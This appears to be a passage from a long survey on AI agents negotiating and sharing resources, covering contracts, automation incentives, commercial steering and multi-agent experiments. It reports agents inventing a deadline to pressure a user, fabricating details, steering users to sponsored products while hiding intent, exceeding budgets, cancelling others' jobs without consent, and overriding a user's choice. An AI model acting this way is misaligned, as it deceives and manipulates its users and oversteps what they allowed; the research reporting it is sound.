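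These agents needed a promise never to reopen the talks. Software may enforce such a promise better than law does, since two people can normally change a contract whenever both agree. The drawback is that the agents could not adjust the terms later. If the adapted machine turned out to be worth only $14,000 to the customer, the customer would not pay $15,000, no other sale could take place, and the machine would go to waste.

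### Contracts that agents wrote themselves

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) built a board game called CT-Bench to test whether agents can write useful contracts for themselves. Two players cross a board of 16 squares, most of them red or blue, and pay a chip of the matching colour for each step. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue. Reaching the far corner earns 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and a player who doesn't get there scores nothing. The players can promise to pay for some of each other's later steps, but they can also break those promises.

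Six models each played against a copy of themselves on 80 boards. On 20 boards both players could finish alone, on 20 each needed the other's help, and on 40 only the blue player needed help. The models included GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen-3-30B, which are all well behind today's best. Without contracts, the models failed to keep 32% of their promises on average, ranging from 1% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Some of these failures happened because a player had run out of chips.

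Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the game, in one of three forms. In a coded contract, the players agreed which squares each would pay for, another model turned the agreement into structured data, and the game made the payments automatically. A player who couldn't pay scored zero. A plain-language contract covered the same kind of promise but used the negotiation as its text, which a judge model reread at every move to decide whether the contract applied. A points contract didn't cover chips. Instead, when a player finished, it transferred up to 20 of that player's points to the other.

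| Contract | Joint score, as share of maximum | Games in which both finished | Both did better than alone, where only one needed help | Other promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% | 0% | 32% |
| Coded | 89% | 79% | 6% | 29% |
| Plain language | 75% | 57% | 9% | 33% |
| Points | 78% | 62% | 10% | 30% |

The coded contract clearly helped by replacing promises, but it made players only slightly more reliable about anything it left out. Enforcement helps most when one side has to perform long before the other. When players could swap chips on the spot, the coded contract helped much less, with a joint score of 84% compared with 81% without a contract.

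Plain-language contracts did worst on boards where the players needed each other most. There, both players finished in 46% of games with a plain-language contract, compared with 61% with no contract. The judge made only 3 mistakes in 1,155 approved moves, so its errors don't explain the gap. Each player needed two chips from the other, but the contracts covered only about 1.3 squares per player, so the two still had to trade. Players with a plain-language contract proposed half as many further trades as players with a coded one, often saying they already had a contract. Similarly, the agents in the catering experiment by Sajja and colleagues never specified what should happen if something went wrong, such as a late or short delivery, unless the researchers prompted them.

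Enforcement also did little to make the deals fair or attractive to both sides. Where only the blue player needed help, the coded contract raised blue's average score by 68% but brought no significant gain to red, who could have finished anyway. Points contracts often favored red instead. On 39% of these boards, the contract required only one player to give the other points, and when red issued an ultimatum, it gained an average of 7.4 points from the contract.

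### Ten firms that automate too much

*The AI Layoff Trap*, by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, describes a case in which many parties can't see each other's moves, and concludes that Coasean bargaining would fail even if negotiating cost nothing.

In the model, several identical firms sell to the same customers, many of whom are also workers. A worker earns a wage of 1 for a task that an AI can do for 0.3, so a firm saves 0.7 by automating it. The worker replaces only 30% of the lost pay and so has 0.7 less income. Half of that would have been spent on the industry's products, so the industry loses 0.35 in sales. With ten firms, the one that automated the task bears a tenth of this loss, 0.035, and its rivals bear the rest. Automating a task also has an extra cost, which rises steadily from 0 for the easiest task to 1 for the hardest.

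A firm acting alone automates until the next task would cost it as much as it gained, which happens at 0.7 − 0.035, or 66.5% of its tasks. If *M* of the *N* firms decide together, they count the sales that each member costs the others. With a saving of *s*, a demand loss of ℓ and a friction of *k*, each member automates a share of

(*s* − *M*ℓ/*N*)/*k*.

The table applies this to ten firms and uses the model's profit formula to calculate each firm's gain over no automation, as a share of its original wage bill.

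| Firms that decide together | Tasks each member automates | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.2% |
| Five | 52.5% | 2.1% | 3.6% |
| Ten | 35% | 6.1% | – |

If all ten firms agreed to automate 35% instead of 66.5%, each would gain about five times as much from automation, and workers would keep more jobs. But if one firm broke the agreement and went back to 66.5%, its gain would rise from 6.1% to 11.1%, while each of the other nine would lose 1.1% of its wage bill. Automating 66.5% is the best choice for each firm whatever the others do.

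Falk and Tsoukalas give several reasons why the ten firms would not reach a lasting agreement. Each has a reason to cheat. The harm is spread so thinly that no pair of firms has much to negotiate about. Rivals can't observe or verify how much a firm has automated, so they can't write a contract about it. And automation is hard to reverse, so punishing a firm that cheats would not undo the damage. Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that the basic obstacle is incentives, not transaction costs.

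### If the firms could check

That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that rivals can't verify automation. Suppose an auditor can count automated tasks, and the ten firms sign an enforceable contract to automate no more than 35% of their tasks. The most a firm can gain by cheating is just under 5% of its wage bill. If each firm puts 5% of its wage bill in escrow and forfeits it for exceeding the limit, none will cheat. Because the firms deposit the money in advance, the penalty works even though automation is hard to reverse.

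Tewolde and colleagues prove a more general version of this. If some outcome is better for every player than what they would get if each acted alone, an enforceable contract with payments can support it, even when cheating would otherwise be every player's best choice. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the players will reach that outcome, because everyone refusing to sign is also stable. They also cite a result by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that one-sided promises of payment are not enough in such games, so the contract should take effect only when the others accept it.

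Other parts of the argument still hold. Without an agreement, each firm still automates 66.5% of its tasks, however visible those tasks are. A deal between one firm and its own workers still ignores the sales that its rivals lose. The 52.5% figure also holds because the calculation already assumes that the five members keep their word. A firm would still have a reason not to sign, because it could free-ride on the others. If nine firms went ahead without the tenth, they would each automate 38.5%, and the outsider would gain 10.0% instead of 6.1%. A contract that required all ten signatures would prevent this only if the nine would actually abandon it when one refused, but they would earn more by going ahead.

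If automation can be verified, the main obstacle is getting every firm to join an agreement to limit it. If it can't, the obstacle is enforcement, but Coase counted checking that the other side keeps a bargain as a transaction cost. Making negotiation free would not remove that cost, though cheaper auditing might. ARIA's tools could let a firm prove how many people it employs without showing competitors its payroll. A firm might still buy the work from a supplier that uses AI and report no automation of its own. An agreement among all the competitors in an industry to limit a technology might also break antitrust law.

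### The tax and what it has to observe

Falk and Tsoukalas propose taxing each automated task by the loss it imposes on other firms. The rate is ℓ(1 − 1/*N*), or 0.315 in the example, nearly a third of the wage. Each firm then stops automating at 0.7 − 0.035 − 0.315, or 35%, without having to trust its rivals.

The tax authority needs to know how much each firm has automated, as would firms bound by a contract. Falk and Tsoukalas reply that it can demand reports, payroll records and audits of what a firm buys. Firms that wanted a deal could open the same records to a private auditor. The state's advantage is that it can also inspect and tax firms that don't want a deal.

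If the government returns the tax revenue to the firms in equal lump sums, each gains the full 6.1%, but if it keeps the revenue, each firm ends up 4.9% below where it would be with no automation. That is worse for the owners than racing to automate without the tax. Falk and Tsoukalas would prefer to spend at least some of the revenue on retraining. If displaced workers recovered 60% of their pay instead of 30%, the demand loss would fall to 0.2 and the tax to 0.18.

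These figures illustrate a theory and do not measure any real industry. The result would reverse if displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, because firms would then automate too little and the right policy would be a subsidy. Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, since workers laid off in earlier waves suffered large and lasting falls in earnings. The rate would also have to be higher than 0.315 if an AI produced more per task than a worker, because each firm would then automate partly to take customers from the others.

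### Promises by those in power

The firms would also have to believe the government would return the money. A ruler who can cancel any promise has trouble making one that people trust, even when everyone would gain from it. Suppose farmers produce 100 a year and the ruler takes 40. If they could be sure the ruler would take only 50, they would invest more and produce 160. The ruler would gain 10 and the farmers 50. But once the bigger harvest was in, the ruler could take 90, so farmers who expected this wouldn't invest.

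Citizens also cannot credibly promise a ruler a pension for giving up power, because a ruler who has stepped down can no longer make anyone pay it. For this reason, Acemoglu rejects what he calls a political Coase theorem, the idea that rulers and citizens would reach efficient policies by bargaining.

Krier argues that public records would deter theft by the state. This argument works well where voters or judges can punish the government, because the records would make theft easier to prove. It is much weaker where nobody can punish the ruler, who could use the same records to find property to seize. Smart contracts and secure chips add little protection if the ruler's police can seize the building that houses them. A government could bind itself better by placing money abroad, beyond its own reach, but the farmers would then depend on a foreign court or bank.

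### Paying people not to do harm

Anyone who can make a binding promise can also make a binding threat. Suppose a man with no factory buys a siren for 10. Running it for a night would cost him 5, bring him nothing, and cost his neighbour 150 in lost sleep. If he demands money to keep it off, she can safely refuse, because carrying out the threat would only hurt him. Now suppose he connects the siren to software that he can't switch off and that will start it at midnight unless she pays. The threat is now credible, and she will pay up to 150. Even if the two split the gain from silence equally, he receives 72.5.

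Once the siren exists, the deal is efficient because she pays and gets to sleep. But he had already wasted 10 on a siren whose only use was to get her to pay him not to sound it. Coase's argument starts with a harm that somebody has an ordinary reason to cause, and doesn't address whether the prospect of payment created the harm. An owner whose night shift would lose money might announce one anyway if he knew that neighbours paid for quiet. To distinguish him from an owner with real orders to fill, the neighbours would have to know whether he would have run the shift if nobody had offered to pay, which only he knows.

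Agents would make such schemes cheaper to run. One program could threaten thousands of households at once and demand from each slightly less than resisting would cost. Krier wants a public record of deals, which the program could use to find households that had paid before.

The oldest remedy is to give the neighbour a legal right to quiet, so that the man with the siren can't lawfully charge for silence. Krier likewise leaves protection from coercion to the state. This works for harms the law already recognises, but not for a new kind of nuisance until a court or legislature has dealt with it.

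The neighbour could also defend herself by committing her agent to a fixed rule never to pay anyone to stop a noise that began after she moved in. If the man can inspect this rule before he buys the siren, he won't buy it. But the rule comes too late if he has already committed himself, and if each commits without seeing what the other has done, the siren runs and both lose. Even when the rule works, her agent would also refuse to pay a new factory owner with a genuine profit of 100 at stake. The owner would run his machines all night, and the two would together lose the 50 that an ordinary Coasean bargain would have saved.

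## Whether agents get what their users want

Enforcement holds people to whatever their agents sign, including deals they would never have made themselves. Suppose a neighbour who holds a right to quiet would normally let a factory run for a night for 150. She may forget to tell her agent that quiet is worth far more to her on the night before an exam. The agent may take a complaint about last week's noise as a refusal to sell at any price, and turn down 400. Or the company that supplies the agent may earn a commission from the factory, and steer it towards settling for 151.

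### Stating preferences and reading them

*The Coasean Singularity?* separates the first two failures. Users have "articulation limits", because nobody can describe everything they want, and agents have "synthesis limits", because they may misread what users do say. Both matter more when a choice depends on many factors. A home seller mostly has to tell her agent how much money she would give up for a quick sale, while a buyer has to explain how she weighs the commute, the schools, the layout, the building's age and much else.

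An agent with a 95% chance of getting each of 20 independent preferences right will get all 20 right only 36% of the time. The chapter therefore predicts that people will delegate first where their preferences are simple. By that measure, negotiating a fee for one delivery truck is easier to delegate than negotiating the sale of building rights next to someone's home.

An agent can correct some errors by checking with its user, but this also gives it a chance to influence the answer. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) includes a negotiation over food, water and firewood in which an agent found a deal worth 21 points to its user, compared with 5 for no deal. The agent urged the user to accept, invented a two-minute deadline and threatened to finalise the deal unless the user objected in time. One example can't establish how often agents do this, but it shows that a user's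 approval may be weak evidence that she wanted the deal.

### Agents that users bring and agents that platforms supply

Steering depends partly on who provides the agent. *The Coasean Singularity?* distinguishes "bring-your-own" agents, which a user takes from site to site, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends its customers. An assistant that shops for its user at both Amazon and Walmart is a bring-your-own agent, while one built into Amazon's site is a bowling-shoe agent. The platform's agent needs little setup and can use data that outsiders can't see, but it may favour the platform's products or ignore a better offer elsewhere.

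Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect platforms' agents to win by default, because platforms already have the users and the data, and want a return on the billions they have invested in AI. Kapoor and colleagues would prefer agents that run on the user's own computer or in an encrypted private cloud and have no obligations to a platform. But few people will build their own agents, so even an agent that a user brings to a platform usually comes from a company with its own interests. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for developers, advertisers and others who influence an agent in their own interests.

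A mild instruction from the company an agent works for can be enough to turn its recommendations against its user's interests. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 language models recommend flights for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The company's instructions encouraged but did not require the models to favour those airlines. When the sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the alternative, 18 of the 23 models still recommended it more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended the expensive flight 64% of the time to users who seemed well off and 49% of the time to those who seemed poor, so this kind of steering does not always affect the poor most.

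People often fail to notice when a chatbot is steering them toward a product. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one from a real catalogue in which a randomly chosen fifth of the titles were sponsored. When a search page placed sponsored titles near the top, 22% of readers chose one. When a chatbot was told to promote those titles, 61% did, and only 22% of the readers in that group reported any bias. With a warning and a "Sponsored" label, 56% chose a sponsored title, which was not significantly lower than 61%. When the chatbot was told to hide its intentions, fewer readers (41%) chose one, but only 15% reported bias.

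It is less clear that these readers were worse off. The sponsored titles were chosen at random, so they were probably no worse than the rest. When offered a dollar in place of their book, about the same share of readers in every group kept the book. Learning about the promotion lowered that share by only about five percentage points in the groups that the chatbot had tried to persuade. But readers were choosing between their book and a dollar, so their choices do not show whether they liked it as much as the book they would have picked without the chatbot. The harm is plainer in the flight experiment, where a user who follows the advice pays nearly double.

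Some companies have little reason to steer users toward particular products. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that a general-purpose assistant need not favour any one merchant, and that merchants who want a salesperson should use a separate agent that is open about its role. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), the main assistants were keeping advertisements in clearly labelled units as of May 2026. ChatGPT could show these below answers for users on the Free and Go plans. However, *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended advertising to 31 European markets in August, and that ads appear most often when people ask for product recommendations.

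Users can also counter the effect of sponsorship by asking for a table. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), adding this request, in about 20 words, removed the effect of sponsorship on the recommendations of all twelve models, except where the sponsored product was harmful. This defence suits advice better than bargaining. A table can show a traveller the cheaper flight, but users whose agents bargain for them usually don't know what the other side would have accepted. A neighbour whose agent settled for 151 can't see that the factory would have paid 400.

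### Sixty-nine employees and 186 deals

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested delegated bargaining with real people and their belongings. Sixty-nine employees in the company's San Francisco office volunteered. Claude interviewed each for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, the company's messaging system, without consulting their users.

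Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants did not know how the versions differed or which one would count. The one that counted was an all-Opus market, in which the agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants then met and exchanged the goods.

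The short interviews left gaps in what the agents knew about their users. One man's agent bought him a snowboard that suited his taste but that he didn't need, because he already owned the same model. Another agent made up details about moving house while arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog. Participants were still broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for a similar service.

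In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. When Anthropic compared sales of the same items across the four versions, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was about an eighth of the average price of about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Participants in the real market averaged 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases, so the two differences would add up to about $14 per person.

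Yet people with the weaker agent did not seem to feel cheated. Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the ratings averaged 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. People can have complaints that don't show up in these averages, because deals that are unfair in opposite directions cancel out. Participants' rankings are more informative. They saw what they would have bought and sold in each of the four markets and ranked the results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 preferred their Haiku result.

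That split could easily be chance, but with only 28 people, it is also compatible with as many as three-quarters of such users preferring Opus. Some participants may have noticed the worse prices but cared more about which things they got. There is therefore good evidence that weaker agents got worse prices, but only suggestive evidence that people can't tell.

Telling an agent how to bargain made no significant difference. Some participants wanted their agents to be nice to colleagues, and others wanted them to start with very low offers. Items from sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also named higher asking prices in their interviews, and once that was accounted for, the difference was not significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining did not pay less.

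These results are limited evidence about other markets because the participants had chosen to take part, worked for Anthropic, which makes and sells both models, and were trading with colleagues. Only 52 of the 69 participants finished the survey. Anthropic assigned the models at random in the mixed markets, but the agents chose whom to trade with, so the price differences may partly reflect Opus finding better opportunities. No business was trying to profit from the other side, and the gaps might be larger in a market where businesses did.

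### Stronger agents against weaker ones

In simulated sales of cars, electronics and houses, weaker agents also got worse prices. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, gave the seller's agent the wholesale price and the buyer's agent a budget, and showed both the retail price. Their baseline was the price DeepSeek-R1 paid when it bought from a copy of itself. When weaker models sold to DeepSeek-R1, they got 9.5% less on average, and GPT-3.5, the worst of them, got 14.1% less. When weaker models bought from it, they paid up to about 2% more.

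These percentages are of the sale price, so they understate how much of her profit a seller loses. A dealer with costs of 80 loses almost half her profit if the price falls from 100 to 90.5. The models are now old and some were very small, so the exact figures matter less than the direction of the effect. In the tournament of 15,000 negotiations, somewhat newer models also divided the gains very unevenly.

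Some agents broke their users' instructions by accepting prices above budget. Qwen2.5-7B did this in about 12% of cases, and even o3 did it in nearly 3%. Other buying agents revealed a generous budget when the seller asked, then paid more than the retail price.

Agents also bargained less hard for users with more to spend. Zhu and colleagues found that the average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller for the largest budgets than for the smallest. This gives users another reason to understate their limits to their own agents, and users who do so can miss deals they would have wanted.

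### The model, its developer and the instructions

*Project Deal* compared two models from one company, so it can't show whether a stronger model would also win against another company's agents. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) separated the effects of a model's capability, developer and instructions. They ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller and a buyer had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity of goods and a payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low.

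Capability mainly affected how much value the agents created and how reliably they avoided bad deals. Each developer's strongest model, its flagship, captured 98.9% of the possible gains on average, compared with 91.0% for the weakest three models. Although all the agents had instructions to refuse any deal that would lose money, the weakest models made deals that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The middle group did so in 0.6%, and the flagships never did. Most of these mistakes came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two of the nine models that do not reason before they answer.

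How the gains were split depended more on the models' developer. When models bargained against copies of themselves, buyers got an average of 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. The table shows the three flagship models. The 60% for Qwen3-Max is calculated from its results against each of the other two.

| Model | Buying from a copy of itself | Buying from the other two | Selling to the other two |
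|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 38% | 55% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 54% | 67% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 91% | 60% | 27% |

Qwen3-Max did very well as a buyer in the first column only because the seller was also Qwen3-Max, which readily accepted low prices. Among models from the same developer, the stronger one did get more, as in *Project Deal*. A GPT-5.2 buyer got 52% of the gain against a GPT-5-mini seller, while a GPT-5-mini buyer got only 35% against a GPT-5.2 seller. Across developers, models with high general ability did not always get a good price.

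The instructions mattered too, which seems to contradict *Project Deal*. Liang and Xu gave each side a number for its patience, which set how quickly its gains shrank with each round, and told both agents both numbers. Buyers got 71% of the gain when they were much more patient than the seller, and 40% when much less patient. Patience, capability, who made the first offer, and whether demand was high or low together explained only 15% of the variation in the buyer's share, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained portion. The analysis left out the developer.

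The two experiments tested different kinds of instruction. In *Project Deal*, telling an agent to "negotiate hard" changed its manner but gave the other side no reason to concede. An agent does have a reason to concede if it knows its opponent loses little by waiting. Patience might not remain an advantage outside the laboratory, where anyone could tell an agent to act patient. Other agents would then have little reason to believe a claim of patience, or their users would choose the same setting. In the experiment that varied patience, talks took longest when both sides were very patient.

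### Cheaper agents, public agents and competition

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, worry that differences between agents will widen differences in power. Some people will have no agent, some will have a worse one, and some will have a single agent while a company has thousands. Two people with equal rights and wealth could still do very differently if only one has a good agent. Sharp and colleagues also say agents could reduce inequality, for instance by giving poor people the help with forms, fees and contracts that rich people already buy.

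Falling prices should help most with serious mistakes. In Liang and Xu's experiment, even the middle group almost never made deals that lost money, so people on cheap plans should avoid the worst bargains once inexpensive models reach that level. It is harder for falling prices to fix how two agents divide the gains, because that depends on how good each agent is relative to the other. According to *The Coasean Singularity?*, copying should keep agents cheap, but their price could rise with the stakes if more computing power produces better results.

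If a better agent would let a landlord raise the rent on each of his 500 flats by $20 a month, he would pay up to $10,000 a month for it, while each tenant would pay at most $20 a month to match it. A company could serve all 500 tenants and spread the cost of an equally good agent among them, but the tenants would then depend heavily on the company's loyalty. If extra computing power soon stops helping, the gap between the landlord's agent and the tenants' agents should narrow. In that case, according to the chapter, agents may be free and funded by advertising, which would give their suppliers a stronger reason to steer users.

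Public funding could provide agents for people whom the market leaves out. Krier wants governments or charities to pay for basic agents, and Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", under which everyone would be entitled to an agent good enough to be useful. They leave open how good that is, and whether the state should supply the agent or subsidise private ones. A single state supplier could lock people in and weaken competition. It would also have a conflict of interest whenever a resident bargained with the state, for example over a new road. Subsidies would avoid that conflict but leave users to choose among private agents whose quality they may be unable to judge. *Project Deal* doesn't show how much a basic agent is worth to someone who would otherwise have none, because everyone in it had an agent.

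The third reply, that competition will drive out weak or disloyal agents, assumes that customers will notice which agents those are and leave them. The participants in *Project Deal* could compare four outcomes, and 11 of 28 still preferred what Haiku had got for them. Ordinary users would see only one. In Salvi and colleagues' main persuasion group, more than three-quarters of the readers reported no bias. Customers like these would not leave a bad supplier, and a supplier that earned commissions could use the money to charge less than an honest rival.

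Users don't all have to notice for themselves, however, because they can read reviews by people who test agents, as car buyers do with cars. *The Coasean Singularity?* predicts strong demand for reliable information about how agents perform. Large companies that make thousands of purchases could measure their agents' results, and Anthropic found the price gap by running the same market several times. Competition may therefore work reasonably well for routine purchases, where testers can repeat the same trade with different agents, but it is likely to work less well for a dispute over one factory, which can't be repeated.

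A single test score would mislead customers of Qwen3-Max, because their results depend on whether it is buying or selling and on which model it faces. Suppliers may tune their agents to do well on a known test. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* notes that auditors often access a model through the interface for programmers, where its answers can differ from those consumers get. Stocker and Lehr conclude that governing such agents will require a system for measuring the results of their bargaining.

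Even a user who learns that her agent is bad may find it hard to switch. Kapoor and colleagues expect an agent to learn so much about its user over the years that a new one would serve her worse at first. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* describes how platforms can also keep rival agents out through terms of service, technical barriers and lawsuits, often without telling users. An early ruling in Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity points towards requiring an agent to have the platform's permission as well as its user's. The paper instead proposes a presumption that anyone entitled to use a service may send an authorised agent, which the platform may restrict only to prevent a concrete harm.

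## How groups of AI agents share resources in experiments

When many agents share a scarce resource, an agent that serves its own user well can still contribute to an outcome that is worse for everyone. Researchers have begun to test this with computing budgets, appointment books, roads and servers. Most of their experiments let agents compete for the resource but not buy or sell it, so the results are only indirect evidence about Coase's claim.

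### One agent for everyone, or one each

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared two ways of serving a group whose members want different things. Either a single agent, called the coordinator, received every user's request, or each user had a separate agent. The experiments covered 77 scenarios in four settings. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max, though not every setting used all five.

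In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers share one night's computing budget, measured in tokens, the units of text that a model produces. In one scenario, four researchers have jobs that need 288 million tokens in total, but the budget is 100 million. Nadia needs 72 million for tests that executives will rely on at Monday's launch review. Viktor wants 54 million for a paper, though his later runs add less than his first few. Omar's 72 million are for routine checks, and he tells his agent to drop as many as it needs to. Rosa's 90 million are for an experiment she hasn't scheduled yet, and she says Friday would be fine.

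All the jobs start automatically and run side by side. If nobody intervenes, they use up the budget in a little over five hours, with about a third of the work done and almost no jobs finished. If Rosa's and Omar's agents cancel their jobs and Viktor's agent cancels half of his, the budget covers the rest. Rosa and Omar have already said they wouldn't mind.

Paliskara and colleagues scored each night by the value of the finished work, as a share of the best possible result. The table shows averages across all computing-budget scenarios for the two Claude models.

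| Who managed the jobs | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that could message each other | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that could not | 7% | 2% |

Free communication helped a lot, but the teams still scored less than half as much as the coordinator. One reason is that many agents did nothing. In teams of four that could talk, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents took at least one action during the night, but in teams of sixteen only 10% did. For GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. The lower scores of larger teams were associated with low participation, late starts and especially spending on jobs that never finished.

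Free riding seems to be only part of the explanation. Each user gains when somebody else cuts back, but Omar and Rosa had given their agents permission to cut back. Paliskara and colleagues suggest that no agent took responsibility for setting priorities. When they added a team lead with no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight outscored the coordinator. The comparison slightly favors the teams, because the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone.

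The system let any agent cancel any job. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times a night, while Sonnet 5 agents did so less than once a night and Opus 5 agents never did. Nights with such takeovers usually scored higher than other nights in the same scenario. A researcher whose job was cancelled overnight might still object, but nobody owed her compensation. If she had owned her tokens, an agent that wanted them would have had to buy them from her.

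Teams also struggled to set priorities when four programmers each wanted a fix in the same software release and the testing machines couldn't check every fix in time. The Claude teams delivered about 80% of the best feasible value, compared with just over 90% for the coordinator. They reached 97% when they had a lead, a list of the release manager's priorities, and an instruction to drop the last fix on the list straight away.

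### Full clinics and shared dinners

In the clinic setting, the appointment book is already full when urgent patients start to call. To fit one of them in that day, an agent has to move a routine patient to another time. Each team had 17 to 52 agents, one for each caller. Opus 5 teams succeeded with 70.5% of urgent patients, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator.

More communication would not have closed this gap. Opus 5 teams that couldn't send messages, but could still read shared patient notes, did better than teams that could send them, by 81.0% to 69.5% on the runs both completed. Even in scenarios where the facts that made a patient urgent arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the facts by the end of the morning for 80% of the patients the Opus 5 teams missed. The agents often knew enough but offered a later date or a place on the waiting list.

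Paliskara and colleagues then told every agent to give urgent patients at least a same-day visit, to act on news about a patient even if it came from a relative, and to make the booking before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 teams. For Sonnet 5 teams, it rose from 65.3% to 91.8%, compared with 74.2% for their coordinator.

The result shows that separate agents can share a resource well when a clear rule settles who comes first. It doesn't show that a well-instructed team beats a well-instructed coordinator, because the coordinators never received these instructions. The original comparison favored the coordinator, because the researchers had selected clinic scenarios that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could handle.

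The clinic's rule gives priority to medical need. An agent that takes a booked slot has to inform the agent that booked it, but doesn't need its permission. This resembles a liability rule, except that the compensation is a new appointment instead of damages. The better instructions made agents apply the rule more firmly, and no bargaining took place.

The fourth setting involves shared meals and trips. In one scenario, four colleagues have $92 for a group dinner. One of them, Darius, can't eat gluten, and he has asked his agent not to spend the shared money on an expensive gluten-free main course. He would rather have two side dishes so that the others can eat properly. If the agent orders him the main course anyway, it may look kind, but it has overridden his choice.

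Across 25 scenarios like this, coordinators honoured the special request about twice as often as teams did (88% versus 44% with Opus 5). In nearly every completed order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order or booking, but in a third to a half of cases the message had not reached that agent when it paid. Agents also overrode the request at least once in 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model.

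Paliskara and colleagues added house rules telling agents not to change another person's items before hearing from that person's agent. Opus 5 teams then honoured 58% of requests but still overrode the person's choice at least once in 73% of runs. Agents therefore don't reliably respect a right just because their instructions mention it, which is a good reason to have software enforce such rights.

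### Fifty agents and two roads

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, studied agents that could not communicate at all. Each morning, 50 agents, all running GPT-5.4-mini, chose between two identical roads. The journey takes close to 20 minutes on an almost empty road and 100 minutes if everyone uses the same one. If the agents split evenly, every journey takes 60 minutes.

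When a daily message told the agents which road had been less crowded the day before, their journeys averaged 64 minutes. The average rose to 95 minutes when the researchers added a sentence warning that many drivers were likely to switch to that road and might make it congested. About 96% of the agents crowded onto one road, apparently because each expected the others to leave it. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone, but the crowding lasted for all 100 rounds. If each agent had chosen its road by tossing a coin, the average would have been about 61 minutes.

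The size of this effect depends on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4-mini averaged between 70 and 75 minutes under the warning when it reasoned before answering. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, got stuck on one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning, and averaged 92 minutes. Newer models and more reasoning therefore don't reliably solve the problem.

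Groups of 20 people who received the same warning averaged 62 minutes. Their habits varied much more than the agents' did. Some people usually took the recommended road and others usually avoided it, and these opposing habits roughly balanced out. The researchers then mixed people and agents in groups of 20, all of whom received the warning.

| Agents in the group | Average for people | Average for agents | Average for everyone |
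|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | – | 62 |
| 5 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| 10 | 57 | 67 | 62 |
| 15 | 44 | 80 | 71 |
| 20 | – | 96 | 96 |

People learned to take the road that the agents avoided. In groups with 15 agents, this brought the average journey down to 71 minutes, compared with 96 minutes in an all-agent group, but the agents bore all of the remaining delay. If those agents had been choosing routes for real commuters, the people who delegated would have had 80-minute journeys, 36 minutes longer than those of people who chose for themselves. Commuters who saw only their own journey times might have blamed traffic rather than their agents.

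### Many copies of one model

A likely explanation is that copies of one model read a shared message in the same way. In October, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested this more directly in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*. Each agent had one job to finish on either of two servers before a deadline. Server A had failed and recovered, but the official status report still listed it as down. In the main test, nine jobs remained, with time for one more attempt. Server A could process six jobs and server B two, so eight of the nine could finish.

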